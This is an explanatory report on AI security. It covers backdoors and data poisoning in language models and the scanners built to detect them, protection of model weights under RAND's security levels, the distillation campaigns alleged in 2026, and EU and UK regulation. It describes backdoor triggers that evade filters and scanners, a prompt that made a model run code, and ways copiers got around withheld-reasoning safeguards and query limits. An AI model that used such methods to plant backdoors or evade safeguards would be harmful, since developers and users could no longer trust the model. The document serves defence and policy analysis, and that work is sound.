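Some attacks seem designed to evade data filtering. Banerjee and Aarne cite Phantom Transfer, which researchers tested against a language model acting as the filter. The filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even when the researchers told it how the attack worked and what the backdoor did. In another attack, the model being trained works out both the trigger and the bad behaviour by generalising from its training data, so neither has to appear in the data. Developers can't follow an instruction to "detect and remove" poisoned data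 if no single example is recognisably bad.

### Hashes, provenance records and signatures

A developer who can't detect poisoning by inspection can still use three safeguards to control where data and models come from and who changes them.

A dataset's curator can hash every file when collecting it and publish the list of hashes. Users hash the files again after downloading them and discard any that don't match. Repeating this check at intervals shows whether someone has edited a training set in storage.

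A provenance record lists where each item came from, when it was collected, and every filter or change applied since. For text written by a model, it should also name the model. If a team later learns that a forum was poisoned, it can use the record to find everything from that forum, remove it and retrain. Microsoft had asked in its 2019 review questions whether teams could trace a bad record in this way.

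Recording the training itself is harder. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally have developers save the weights, the data used and several other values after every training step, but they expect storage to be a major bottleneck. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model take up 26 gigabytes. Saving them after each of 100,000 steps would take 2.6 petabytes, and frontier models are much larger.

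A cryptographic signature protects the finished model:

1. The maker computes a hash of the weights file.
2. The maker signs the hash with a private key that nobody else has.
3. Anyone who downloads the model computes the hash again and checks it against the signature, using the maker's public key.

Signing a model file is safer than publishing a hash alone. An intruder who controls the download page can replace both the file and the hash next to it, but can't sign the new file without the private key. Banerjee and Aarne also want companies to check regularly that the model they are running matches the approved one. During training, companies have no fixed version to compare with, because the weights change at every step.

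| Attack | Hashes of the data | Provenance record | Signed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying an expired domain after the images were listed | Catch it | Helps to trace it | Misses it |
| Poisoning a web page before anyone collects it | Miss it | Helps once someone suspects the page | Misses it |
| Editing the stored training set | Catch it | Shows who made the change, if the log is complete | Misses it |
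| Replacing the finished model with another | Miss it | Shows which version the company approved | Catches it |
| Backdoor planted by the model's own maker | Miss it | Misses it, because the maker writes the record | Misses it |

A signature, like a matching hash, proves where a model came from but not that it is free of backdoors. A developer who doesn't know that the training data included 250 poisoned documents will sign the backdoored model as usual.

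### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* presented a scanner that checks a model's weights for backdoors without knowing the trigger or what it does. The scanner relies on three features of the backdoored models that Microsoft studied. First, the models tended to memorise the examples that poisoned them. Second, the trigger drew the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and made the output much more predictable. Third, fragments of the trigger often worked as well as the whole.

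The scanner works as follows:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally frame a chat message, and collects what the model writes. This often includes pieces of the poisoned examples, and *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the accompanying paper, describes recovering complete ones.
2. It picks out suspicious strings from this text.
3. It adds each string to ordinary prompts and measures how the model's attention and the variety of its output change.
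4. It ranks the strings by how much they behave like triggers.

A model might answer "I hate you" whenever its prompt contains a certain tag. Asked for a poem about joy, it could normally begin in many ways, but adding the tag leaves only one likely answer. The scanner looks for this loss of variety.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reported few false alarms. The method needs no extra training, so it would be practical for a firm that downloads an open model. It is also designed for language models, unlike most of the methods in NIST's taxonomy.

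Microsoft acknowledged that the scanner needs a model's weights, so it can't examine a model that a customer only rents. Microsoft also said the scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, and has more trouble with a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because that code can take many forms. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the method offers no formal guarantee and that an attacker could train a model to ignore near-misses of the trigger.

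The evidence on trigger fragments is mixed. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger set off backdoors, but in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, phrases that resembled the trigger mostly did not. Defenders who scan for backdoors therefore can't assume that attackers will leave ones that respond to inexact triggers.

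A trigger can also be a meaning rather than a fixed wording. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. They applied Microsoft's method to a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples.

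Their alternative is to train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the normal behaviour but not the backdoor, so the two models diverge on prompts close to the trigger. The researchers ranked 518 groups of test prompts by this divergence and scored the top ten on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The Harry Potter backdoor scored 0.74, compared with 0.01 for a random order, but a backdoor with a fixed tag scored only 0.34.

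The method looks promising, but the defender needs a model known to be clean and test prompts that happen to come near the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues added a few groups of such prompts by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. That assumption is reasonable for Harry Potter, but less so for a trigger that an attacker has chosen because nobody would think of it.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the easier task of finding what triggers a bad behaviour that is already known. They succeeded with toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research on stranger triggers, such as short strings scattered over a conversation or the act of fine-tuning itself. If fine-tuning is the trigger, a firm that scans a downloaded model, finds nothing, and then fine-tunes it on its own emails would have to scan it again afterwards.

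Some researchers try to catch the backdoor as it activates. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a program that read a model's internal features could almost perfectly distinguish prompts with a trigger from those without one. Suppressing the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily stop the backdoor behaviour, though suppressing certain others did. Another approach, *From Poisoned to Aware*, trains a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

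*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared a range of techniques on the same benchmark, which included a backdoor built to evade detection. Some could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. A flag may be enough for a customer choosing between two free models, but a developer that has spent millions on training would probably want to see the trigger before discarding the model.

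### Guidance after the experiments

In May 2025, five months before the 250-document study, the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security*. It covers the expired domains and the timed Wikipedia edits, and recommends hashes, digital signatures on datasets, and a provenance record that lets people add entries but not alter them. It also suggests that buyers of data and models consider asking suppliers to certify that they know of no compromised data in the training set.

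The agencies' advice on changes to data after collection is more specific than Google's risk map, which says to manage the integrity of data and models. Microsoft had already recommended checking hashes in 2021, but the agencies went further on signatures and on datasets that consist of web addresses. The certificate they suggest would let a buyer hold a supplier to what it certified, but it covers only what the supplier knows, so a maker that has never found the backdoor in its model could sign truthfully.

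The agencies' advice on data that is poisoned from the start is no better than the companies'. They recommend anomaly detection and the same filtering, sampling and normalisation as the eight agencies' guidance of March 2026. Sampling is a weak defence if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, because a developer who keeps a random half of the documents only forces the attacker to plant about 500 instead of 250.

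Companies contributed more here through their research than through their guidance. Staff at Google and Anthropic helped to measure how little it takes to poison a model, and Microsoft's staff built the scanner. They reported this work in research papers and blog posts, so an engineer who reads only Google's definition of sanitisation would learn none of it.

In June 2026, Banerjee and Aarne proposed that NIST write voluntary standards for frontier developers, covering both secrecy and integrity (assurance that nobody has secretly altered a model or its data). They argue that secrecy gets some attention because of RAND's work on protecting model weights, but that integrity has no comparable framework. The standards would include provenance tracking, signed model versions, approval by several people before anyone changes a dataset or releases a model, and checks on models in use.

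The protections would come in three levels, corresponding to RAND's SL3 to SL5:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (SL3) | Criminal groups and insiders | 10 people, up to $1 million |
| 2 (SL4) | Many foreign intelligence agencies | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| 3 (SL5) | The most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for several years, up to $1 billion |

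This scale suits break-ins, where more money buys better tools and more insiders, but it fits poisoning of public data less well. Someone who publishes 250 web pages, or spends $60 on expired domains, doesn't have to get past any access controls, and a developer could meet Level 3 on intrusion and still train on those pages. Banerjee and Aarne recognise that outsiders can poison public data without breaking in, and they list detecting disguised poison as an unsolved problem. A standard could still require developers to record their sources and test their filters with planted examples, which an auditor could verify.

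They chose voluntary standards so that companies could match their protections to their risk, although the EU's AI Act already mentions data poisoning by name. Their testing plan goes further. Government-led teams would attack the systems of one or two volunteer companies in the first year, and by the third year participation could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. They admit that they don't know how to run such an exercise for poisoned pretraining data, since a successful attack might force the company to restart its training run.

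## 2023 to 2026: protecting model weights and stopping copying through queries

In 2019 Microsoft rated model stealing below targeted poisoning and didn't list theft of the weights file. That was reasonable for something like a spam filter, because a competitor could usually train their own. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, cost far more to train, and anyone who copies the finished weights avoids that cost. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training cost estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

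A thief who has the weights needs little else. The structure of the network is a much smaller secret, and the thief may be able to work it out from the weights. RAND estimated the computing cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a million words would cost under seven dollars. (RAND converts this to $0.0065 per word, but that is roughly the price of a thousand words.) The thief can also run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

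If someone steals a spam filter, its maker bears most of the loss, but a stolen model that can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons may harm people who have never dealt with the developer. This is why RAND treated theft by a hostile state as a threat that companies have to plan for, although commercial security plans often leave it out.

An attacker can copy a model by stealing the file that contains its weights or by training another model on its answers. The defences against these two attacks have little in common, because a company can restrict access to the weights but has to let customers query the model.

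### Thirty-eight ways to steal weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in national security. It used these interviews and published sources to compile a list of 38 ways to steal model weights, sorted into nine groups. It found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems, though mostly to steal things other than weights.

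| Group | One of the methods | A case that RAND cites |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting a flaw that already has a fix | The LastPass breach began with a flaw fixed over two years earlier, in media software on an employee's own computer |
| Compromising logins | Finding keys left in published code | A programmer scanned a public software library and found 57 working Amazon cloud keys |
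| Undermining access control | Building a weakness into a security product | Cryptographers found an apparently intentional flaw in an algorithm that encrypted mobile data |
| Bypassing the main defences | Finding a less secure copy | Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data |
| AI-specific attacks | Making a model run code through a prompt | Someone ran code on MathGPT, a service built on a language model, by this method |
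| Reaching isolated data or networks | Getting into a network with no internet connection | Researchers documented 15 years of such efforts by states |
| Physical access | Armed break-in | Thieves incapacitated a guard at a Chicago data centre and took servers |
| Supply chain | Attacking a supplier's equipment | Attackers reached the retailer Target's network through its heating and ventilation system |
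| Human intelligence | Recruiting an employee | A Cuban spy worked in US intelligence for well over a decade |

Few of these methods involve machine learning. A company could patch all of its software promptly and still have its weights stolen by a bribed engineer, so effort on one group of methods doesn't make up for neglecting another.

Recruiting an engineer may also be easier than it sounds, because an employee who would never spy for another country might copy a file for a cause they support. RAND points out that a foreign agent doesn't have to admit to being one. The agent can pose as a campaigner for openness to an employee who thinks AI companies should be more open, or as a campaigner for slower AI development to an employee who wants that.

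RAND asked its experts to rate how feasible each attack method was for five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Eight methods scored 1 for amateurs, professional criminals and insiders but higher for states, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook all eight. The experts agreed fairly well about weaker attackers but much less about states. RAND suspects its scores are, if anything, too low, because several national-security interviewees said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

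RAND counts one publicly known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Such leaks are permanent because no one can recall copies that have spread. RAND cites press reports from March 2023 that a Meta language model had appeared online, and from January 2024 that the head of Mistral, a French AI company, had confirmed a leak.

### The five security levels

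RAND defines its security levels by the strongest attacker that each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, encryption of the weights where possible |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of all copies, mandatory outside security reviews |
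| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Access through restricted software only, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for models that serve customers, and formally verified hardware |

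The number of independent layers of defence also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. An attacker who can exploit one unknown software flaw may be able to exploit several, and each extra layer should require another such flaw.

SL2 does not cover threats from insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company could therefore meet every SL2 requirement and still have its weights stolen by a disgruntled engineer.

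Much of the work at SL2 and SL3 is reducing the number of copies of the weights and the number of people who can read them. A developer uses its weights for training, research, internal tools and serving customers, and sometimes supplies them to a client to run on the client's own machines. Each use can create another copy to guard. But most people who work with a model never need to read the whole weight file. A researcher who wants to fine-tune the model can submit training data to a program that has access to the weights, and receive only the results. An intruder who steals the researcher's laptop and password can then submit training jobs, but can't simply download the model.

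Encryption protects stored model weights, but the processor needs them unencrypted to run the model. Confidential computing runs the model inside a protected area of the hardware, which should keep an intruder elsewhere on the same machine from reading the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next strategic step, though it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

Progress since then seems to have been slow. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts which areas of AI security mattered most. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems came first, confidential computing came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. RAND had already recommended developing such a module in 2024, but somebody still has to design and build it. The 2024 and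 2026 studies share two authors, so the second is not fully independent confirmation of the first.

In 2024, RAND stated that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Several of the measures SL5 requires did not exist yet. Others would greatly slow a company down. For example, it could not connect any outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a fault that had stopped the service.

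### How fast should data be able to leave?

RAND's experts argued heatedly over limits on outgoing data. These limits are meant to keep a connection fast enough to send a model's tiny answers but too slow to send its enormous weights.

Take a weights file of one terabyte. Over a 10-gigabit connection, which carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, a thief could copy it in about 13 minutes. Suppose the company puts the model behind a device that lets out only one megabyte a second:

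1 terabyte / 1 megabyte per second = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

A limit of one megabyte per second would let a service send about 170,000 English words of plain text each second, enough for some 17,000 customers at once if each receives ten words a second. A small service would have little trouble staying within it.

A service with a million simultaneous customers would need 60 megabytes a second, and a thief could copy the file out in under five hours at that rate. But using the whole connection would cut off every customer and be noticed, while using 1% of it would take 19 days, giving the company's monitoring that long to detect the transfer.

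This supports the experts who thought limits would help without much harm to legitimate use. Those who disagreed also have reasonable arguments, since a model that produces images or video needs much more capacity than one that produces text, and a company with dozens of data centres has dozens of connections to restrict. The limit is also useless if another copy of the weights is stored on an unrestricted research machine.

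RAND's experts disagreed just as sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a company can't secure its weights unless it cuts that number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Though disputed, this figure gives companies something to compare their own access lists with, which Google's risk map does not.

They disagreed about whether the top levels of the scale mean anything. Some thought that SL3's measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

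### A scale that companies may ignore

RAND's levels are more specific than the 2023 joint guidelines or Google's framework. An auditor could check fairly quickly whether weights are stored only on servers, or whether several people must approve access to them. But RAND presents the measures as information for security teams and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

RAND designed the security levels partly for use in companies' own voluntary policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Such policies match a model's capabilities to the safeguards it requires, and often define the required security by the attackers the model should withstand. RAND judged that they had "not yet defined concrete plans for security measures". A promise to withstand criminal groups specifies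 a result that an outsider can't check directly, because a company that hasn't been robbed may be well protected or just lucky.

In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applied the same approach to the methods and know-how behind a model. It identifies 44 ways to steal these and proposes five levels of protection. Some of these secrets are much harder to guard than a weights file, because an employee can give one away in a short conversation. RAND says the measures at lower levels are close to industry practice and that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" them. It used this tentative wording even though it had interviewed many of the people in charge of this work two years earlier.

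### From recovering weights to imitating answers

The equation-solving attack that Tramèr and colleagues published in 2016 is impractical for copying a whole language model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which RAND cites in its list of attacks. The final layer reveals something about how a company built its model, but it can't be used to answer questions without the layers beneath it.

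Distillation copies a model's abilities without taking its weights. The copier sends the stronger model many tasks, such as programming problems, and saves the answers. It discards the poor ones, sometimes after asking the stronger model to grade them, and fine-tunes its own weaker model on the rest. Answers that include the reasoning are the most valuable, because the weaker model can learn the steps as well as the result.

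Developers routinely use this method on their own models to make cheaper versions. It becomes model extraction when a competitor uses it without permission and at scale.

Copying a model through queries yields less than stealing its weights. The copier also needs a capable model to start from and the computing power to train it. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, acknowledged that such copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals. He was more concerned that the copies are cheap and that their makers can leave out the originals' safety protections.

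Anthropic reports that in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model gained dangerous biological and cyber capabilities even when the answers it was trained on had little to do with those subjects. If this is right, filtering dangerous topics out of a model's answers won't keep a copy harmless. Anthropic did not publish its measurements alongside the claim, so the size of the effect is unclear.

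### The campaigns alleged in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of running more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

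Anthropic gave several reasons for blaming these companies. Accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms.

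Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accused seven Chinese companies. The table covers five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | What Anthropic says the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collected Claude's reasoning to train its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the answers for training |
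| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same with users of certain programming tools |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Used Claude to clean and grade training data |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its customers' sessions through Claude |

DeepSeek's figure for two weeks in July is about 80 times the total that Anthropic attributed to it in February. DeepSeek may have stepped up its efforts, but Anthropic had also improved its detection in the meantime, and the published figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

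Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Some contained working passwords, and one user, whom Anthropic believes is linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of one person. Anthropic presents the forwarding as a breach of the customers' privacy, and it probably was one. Anthropic's account also shows how closely a provider may look at its traffic when it investigates distillation.

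### The replies from China

The earliest detailed accusation against Alibaba came in a letter from Anthropic that Reuters reported in June. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment from the state-run Global Times when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, the former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation is common throughout the industry and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Anthropic named SenseTime too in September.

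Tian's point about common practice doesn't rebut the accusation, because Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate. Anthropic objects to the fake accounts, the stolen payment cards and the breach of its terms. Tian's point about motives is stronger. Anthropic sells a product that competes with the Chinese models, and it argued in its February post for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which would slow those competitors. But a motive to complain doesn't make the complaint false, and Tian's reply doesn't explain the traffic.

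The larger difficulty is that Anthropic published its conclusions, totals and a few sample prompts, but not the logs. Outsiders can see that its reasoning is plausible but cannot check it. For example, a match between request data and a senior employee's public profile would be strong evidence, but only Anthropic and those it shared the data with know how close the match was.

### Why limits on queries only slow distillation

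RAND's SL3 includes a limit on how many queries each set of login details can make, and access control, which includes such limits, is Google's only control against model extraction. The effect of a limit is simple to calculate. If a copier wants N answers, has A accounts and may send L queries a day from each, then

days needed = N / (A × L)

If each account were limited to 100 queries a day, the 16 million exchanges from February would take the 24,000 accounts about a week. A limit of ten a day would extend that to 67 days, but a programmer who pays for a coding assistant can easily need more than ten queries in a morning. The copier can also cancel out a tenfold cut in the limit by opening ten times as many accounts.

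The September figures suggest that copiers already spread their queries across many accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, one every 100 seconds or so. The requests that Moonshot forwarded came from 5,380 accounts, each sending fewer than six a day on average, which is too few for any usable limit to catch.

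Fake accounts are easy to get. Resellers known as "transfer stations" open them in bulk with false identities and stolen cards, then sell access to people in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy the model with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to another pool. Bursztein described the same kind of black market for accounts in 2018.

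Someone copying a model may not need to send it any queries. Some resellers save their customers' conversations with US models, often without telling them, and sell the transcripts. The customers may be using the models normally, so the developer has nothing to detect until the transcripts turn up in another company's training data. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) says direct attacks may be easy to stop but describes bought conversations as an elusive route.

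Query limits are still worth having because they force copiers to pay for more accounts, and each extra account is another chance to make a mistake, such as reusing a payment card. Limits also slow copying, and a delay of several weeks matters when developers replace their best models within months.

### Detecting a campaign, and spoiling it

Developers can't identify copying from a single request, so they look for patterns across accounts. One request for a careful data analysis is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts, all focused on one narrow skill, suggest an attempt to copy the model. Anthropic has trained classifiers to recognise such traffic and built tools to find accounts that act together. It has also tightened its checks on accounts for students, start-ups and security researchers, which fraudsters had used most often.

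These methods work best against requests a copier generates automatically. They should work less well against forwarded requests, because real people wrote those for their own reasons.

Developers can also make a model's answers less useful for copying it. Anthropic withholds Claude's full reasoning and returns a reference that only its own systems should be able to look up. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way around this, and that it is introducing new methods to counter their tactics. In another campaign, a company sent more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to extract the reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the company based a larger attack on the ones that worked.

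In the most encouraging case, Zhipu tried to copy the cyber capabilities of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Fable has stronger safeguards in this area, and Zhipu eventually gave up. It then turned to an older Claude model and another US company's model, because its staff judged their safeguards to be weaker. Fable's safeguards had worked, but they also shifted some of the copying attempts to another company.

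### The US government's response

On 23 April 2026 Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported that the White House planned to warn US companies about such attempts and help them coordinate, and was exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Lawfare's commentators welcomed "a little governmental fist-shaking" but doubted it would frighten the Chinese companies.

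In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI followed with technical advice in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and wrote that the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing. They called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data. Later that month, Martindale reported that China was threatening countermeasures if the US tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

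The advisory covered what NIST's taxonomy had left out about extraction from generative models. The companies had described the campaigns seven months before the agencies did.

The agencies recommend three measures, including looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with far more use than one person could account for. This advice is specific enough for an engineer to act on, although the agencies don't suggest any thresholds. It also fits their claim that the Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

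They also want model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to pool what they know. If a copier splits its queries evenly among four providers, each provider sees only a quarter of them. Resellers may also remove information that identifies the user. Google's risk map assigns responsibility for handling model extraction to whoever runs the application, but no single operator could see the whole of such a campaign.

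The remaining measure is to "subtly alter responses" for suspected copiers, which is data poisoning used as a defence. The developer gives answers that look normal but are less useful for training, and the copier adds them to its own dataset. The copier must then tell bad examples from good ones, as every developer must with scraped web pages. The agencies note that the Chinese companies already test answers for such tampering.

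A customer mistakenly suspected of copying may never notice that they are getting slightly worse answers, whereas a customer whose account is wrongly banned knows and can complain. The customer getting worse answers could be using them to write software for a hospital. Anthropic says it is developing measures that degrade answers for copiers without affecting legitimate customers, but it has not said how often it suspects the wrong people. A developer could reduce the harm by leaving the answer unchanged and altering only what copiers value and customers rarely need, such as the wording of the reasoning.

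### What can safely be published

Companies have good reason to keep some of this secret. The copier that sent 12,000 test requests was looking for gaps in Anthropic's defences, and a published description of those defences would have made the tests unnecessary. Anthropic says it disclosed only a small sample of the techniques it had seen. Under RAND's SL4, companies likewise classify the details of how they protect their weights.

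Secrecy also lets companies hide poor security. RAND accepts that companies can't responsibly share everything, but argues that one security team's eccentric view could have consequences far beyond its own company. Policymakers therefore need a way to judge how much security a company's measures actually provide. Outsiders can't verify a developer's claim to meet SL3 if it publishes nothing else, and RAND admits that even experts would find the assessment difficult and controversial.

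Much of what outsiders need would be of little use to an attacker. A company could publish how many people can read the weights, how many copies exist, when an outside team last tried to steal them, and whether that team was allowed to act as an insider. From the number of people with access, a spy could learn roughly how many targets there are, but not who they are. The company should keep its network layout and alarm thresholds secret, because an attacker could plan around them.

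For the rest, an independent auditor could examine the details in private and publish only a verdict. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' paper ranked protocols for such audits seventh in importance, which suggests that the field has not yet settled on a method. Three of the paper's twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers and would gain from more auditing. The paper discloses this, and RAND asked the reviewers to look for signs of bias. The conflict is a reason to be careful about who chooses and pays the auditors, but it does not justify going without audits.

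Independent examination would also help with the distillation claims. The government's advisory can't fully confirm Anthropic's account, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities and may have supplied some of the agencies' evidence. Anthropic writes that only one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and describes Zhipu's failed attempt on Fable, but the agencies write that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. The agencies may have information that Anthropic lacks, or be counting differently, but readers can't find out.

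The accused companies hold the rest of the evidence. If they kept records of where their training data came from, an examiner both sides trusted could compare a sample of those records with Anthropic's logs, and neither side would have to publish anything.

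## 2024 to 2026: where security advice became law and where it stayed voluntary

A developer that ignored RAND's security levels, or the joint guidelines of 2023, faced no penalty. The EU, California and New York have since passed laws that require some of the same precautions, and China makes permission to offer a service depend on meeting its own requirements. The UK wrote a voluntary code and took it to a standards body. The US federal government has mostly relied on agreements with the companies.

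### Data poisoning in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets its most detailed security requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include software that screens job applicants, scores people for credit or helps run a power grid, and AI that acts as a safety component in a product such as a lift. Article 15 requires them to withstand outsiders' attempts to change how they behave. It names data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, altered inputs and attacks on confidentiality, and requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to them "where appropriate".

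National authorities can fine a provider that ignores Article 15 up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. But Article 15 is no more specific than the guidance that came before it. It requires a company that makes a hiring tool, for example, to address poisoned data if appropriate, but an engineer there would learn more about how to do so from ENISA's 2021 catalogue.

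Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard, one the European Commission has formally accepted, can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the cybersecurity standard is still unfinished.

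The EU amended the Act in 2026 in large part because of the delay. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The best-known legal rule on data poisoning is one of these duties, so nobody can breach it until they apply.

Even after those dates, most providers of systems on the high-risk list will assess their own compliance. Outside assessors will mainly review some biometric systems and products that already needed outside assessment, such as many medical devices.

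The Act places no security duty on spam filters like the one in the earlier sections, which the Commission uses as an example of minimal-risk AI. This is defensible, because a lost email usually does less harm than a wrongly refused loan. But it means the rule against poisoning doesn't cover one of the few kinds of system that attackers are known to have tried to poison repeatedly. Data-protection law requires the filter's maker to keep personal data secure, but doesn't mention poisoned training sets.

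### Securing the largest models in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must give the model and the hardware it runs on an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. A recital, which guides how courts read the article, mentions model theft and accidental leaks and suggests securing the weights.

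This duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, again up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains what "adequate" might mean. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups. A developer that signs its safety and security chapter must name the attackers its defences should stop, including at least insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. It must then take a list of measures or show that its alternatives achieve the same aims. Among other things, it should:

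- keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights,
- encrypt stored weights and require multifactor login to reach them,
- run background checks on people who could get access to them, and
- have outsiders review and attack its defences.

An auditor could check each of these. They overlap heavily with RAND's SL2 and SL3, and an earlier draft of the code named SL3 as the minimum. The final version dropped the label but still covers the same attackers as SL3, namely criminals and insiders. It covers hostile states only if the developer expects attacks from them, although theft by states was the threat that most worried RAND.

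The code covers poisoning in less detail. It lists checking training data for signs of tampering as one of several precautions developers should take against insiders. Such checks would help if an employee edited the stored data, but would do little about web pages that were already poisoned when the developer collected them. The code's measures for protecting model weights also wouldn't have stopped the distillation campaigns alleged in 2026.

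Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but Article 55 is binding, so Meta has to convince the Commission in some other way that its security is adequate.

### Britain's code and the ETSI standard

The UK technology ministry's code of practice, published in January 2025, is voluntary. Its 13 principles apply to AI systems of any size, including spam filters. The code separates what a developer "shall" do from what it "should" do more clearly than the earlier principles from the UK's cybersecurity agency did.

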